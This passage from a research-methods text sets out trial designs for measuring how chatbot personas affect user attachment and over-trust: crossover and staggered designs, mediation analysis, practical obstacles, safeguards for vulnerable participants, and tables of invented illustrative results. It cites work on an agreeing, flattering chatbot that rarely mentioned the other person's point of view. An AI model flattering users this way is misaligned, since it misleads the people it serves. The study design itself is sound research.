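| Mediation analysis | A possible route from the persona to the outcome | Something else affects both the intermediate step and the outcome |

In a crossover trial, everyone uses both personas in random order, so lasting differences between people don't affect the comparison. If a person's two scores correlate at 0.7, about 470 people are enough to detect a difference of 0.10 standard deviations. A trial with a separate group for each persona would need about 1,600 people per group.

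A crossover design, in which each person uses both personas, loses its advantage of needing fewer participants if the first persona has lasting effects. Suppose the warm persona raises attachment by 0.10 and half of this remains after a switch to the plain one. The measured difference is then 0.05 for people who start with the warm persona and 0.10 for people who start with the plain one. The average is 0.075, which is a quarter too low. Users will remember the first persona even when a new conversation clears the model's memory. Hwang and colleagues found that people's views of their own companion predicted how they saw a new chatbot, so carry-over is a serious risk for attachment. Crossovers are better suited to measuring over-trust, because researchers can test each persona with new questions.

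In a staggered rollout, a provider introduces a new persona to randomly chosen groups of users at different times. The groups still waiting for the change show what would have happened without it. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o for most users at once, which ruled out this comparison.

When researchers roll out a new persona to groups at different times, they should compare each group only with people who have not switched yet. Suppose group A gets the persona in week 1 and group B in week 3, and attachment rises by one point in every week of use. Between weeks 2 and 3, attachment in B rises by one point because B has just switched, and attachment in A rises by one point because the effect is still growing. Comparing the two changes would wrongly suggest that the persona has no effect.

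A withdrawal trial like the one by Zhao and colleagues could isolate the persona if it had a third group. Some users would keep their usual chatbot, some would use the same model with a plain persona, and some would have no chatbot. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of losing the persona, and comparing the last two would show the effect of losing everything else. Recruitment would remain a problem, because Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users and found 1,250 who met all their criteria, which included willingness to give up AI for payment.

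Researchers use mediation analysis to investigate why a persona has an effect. If a warm persona makes people feel understood, and people who feel understood become attached, the analysis multiplies the sizes of these two effects to estimate how much of the attachment comes from feeling understood. Randomly assigning people to personas prevents confounding only in the first effect. Loneliness, for instance, could influence both feeling understood and attachment, which would bias the estimate of the second.

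Hwang and colleagues tested one possible weakness in their model by reversing its two intermediate steps: feeling a social bond with a companion, and confiding in or engaging with it. About half of the routes that had been significant were still significant in reverse, so the data fit either order for those routes.

If a persona harms people by making them talk for longer, adjusting for how much they used the chatbot removes that harm from the estimate. The adjustment may also introduce bias, because people who talk for a long time to a dull chatbot probably differ from people who do so with a charming one. Fang and colleagues made this adjustment in their first analysis, although people spent longer with the engaging voice (6.2 minutes a day) than with text (4.4 minutes).

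To test an explanation properly, researchers have to randomise the intermediate step it proposes. For example, Cheng and colleagues noticed that an agreeing chatbot rarely mentioned the other person's point of view. An experimenter could make an agreeing chatbot mention that point of view to a randomly chosen half of its users and see whether they became more willing to apologise than the other half.

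### Practical obstacles

Providers change their defaults without warning. Outside researchers can keep using one dated release through the programming interface, but it soon stops being the default that people use. If they study the consumer app instead, it may change partway through the study. To allow for this, they can enroll people in all groups at the same time, so that a change reaches every group at the same point, and send the app the same test messages every day to find out when it changed. An update could still alter the default persona while a chatbot given the researchers' own prompt behaves much as before. Researchers should then report the results from before and after the update separately.

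Prompts are also a weak and uneven way to set a persona. Kirk and colleagues prompted two commercial models for increasing levels of friendliness and compared them with a steered Llama model. A step up in friendliness that raised Llama's score by 2.39 points on the ten-point scale raised Claude's by 1.83 and GPT-4o's by 0.78. The same prompt can produce a much larger contrast in one model than in another. Steering gives more control, but it requires access to the model's activations, which outside researchers don't have for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

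Only a chatbot's provider can randomise its default persona. Outside researchers can ask volunteers to paste in custom instructions, but the volunteers then know they have changed something. Working with a provider solves this problem but creates a conflict of interest. One of the five researchers in the Agnes AI experiment worked for the company, and OpenAI staff took part in the trial by Fang and colleagues. The results would be more credible if the provider published its planned analysis in advance and let outsiders analyse the data and publish whatever they found.

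Effects on the people most at risk are the hardest to study. A trial that excludes people with serious depression or delusions is safer, but it can't show whether a persona harms them. Researchers could include them and assign each person either to keep their current chatbot or to switch to one that is less flattering or makes fewer emotional claims. That way, nobody would be given a persona that the researchers expect to be worse. A sudden loss of warmth could also hurt, so participants who switch would need notice, a gradual change and the option to return to their usual chatbot.

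Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button that ended the session and alerted the team, although people used it only for technical problems. They also provided educational material every week and a longer explanation at the end. Their participants came from the general population, so a trial with vulnerable users would need more safeguards, including clinicians on call and rules agreed in advance for stopping early. The debriefing in *Tailored to you* explained that the researchers had designed the AI's behaviour for the experiment, which is a useful precaution when a study includes wrong advice.

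### Results that would favour each explanation

Suppose researchers measure users' sadness at losing the chatbot on a scale from 0 to 100. In the baseline column, people with a plain persona, a practical task and the label "general assistant" average 30. Each other column changes one thing about that group. In the last column, people have asked for a companion persona but still get the plain one. The numbers are invented and show what each explanation predicts if it is the only one that applies.

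| Main cause | Starting group | Companion persona | Personal task | "Companion" label | People who asked for a companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 30 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Task | 30 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Label | 30 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Selection | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 40 |

Real results would probably mix these patterns, and the sizes of the differences would show how much each cause contributes. The effect of one cause may also depend on another. If the companion persona scored 32 with a practical task and 45 with a personal one, while the plain persona scored 30 with both, a warm manner would matter mainly when people talk about their lives. A developer could then make the default persona plainer in those conversations and keep it unchanged in others.

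The table would also include the shipped default. Suppose the plain persona scored 30 for attachment and the companion scored 40. If the default scored 31, its existing manner would add little attachment. If it scored 38, the default would already have most of the companion persona's effect. The pattern could differ for other outcomes. For instance, the label might not affect attachment but make people accept more wrong answers, in which case changing the tone would not protect them.

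A result of no difference would be informative only if the trial were large enough. With 1,600 people in two equal groups and an earlier measure that correlates at 0.7 with the outcome, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.07 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero would rule out an average effect of 0.10. With 200 people, the interval would extend about 0.20 either side, and an estimate of zero would be compatible with every effect on loneliness or social satisfaction that the longer trials have reported.
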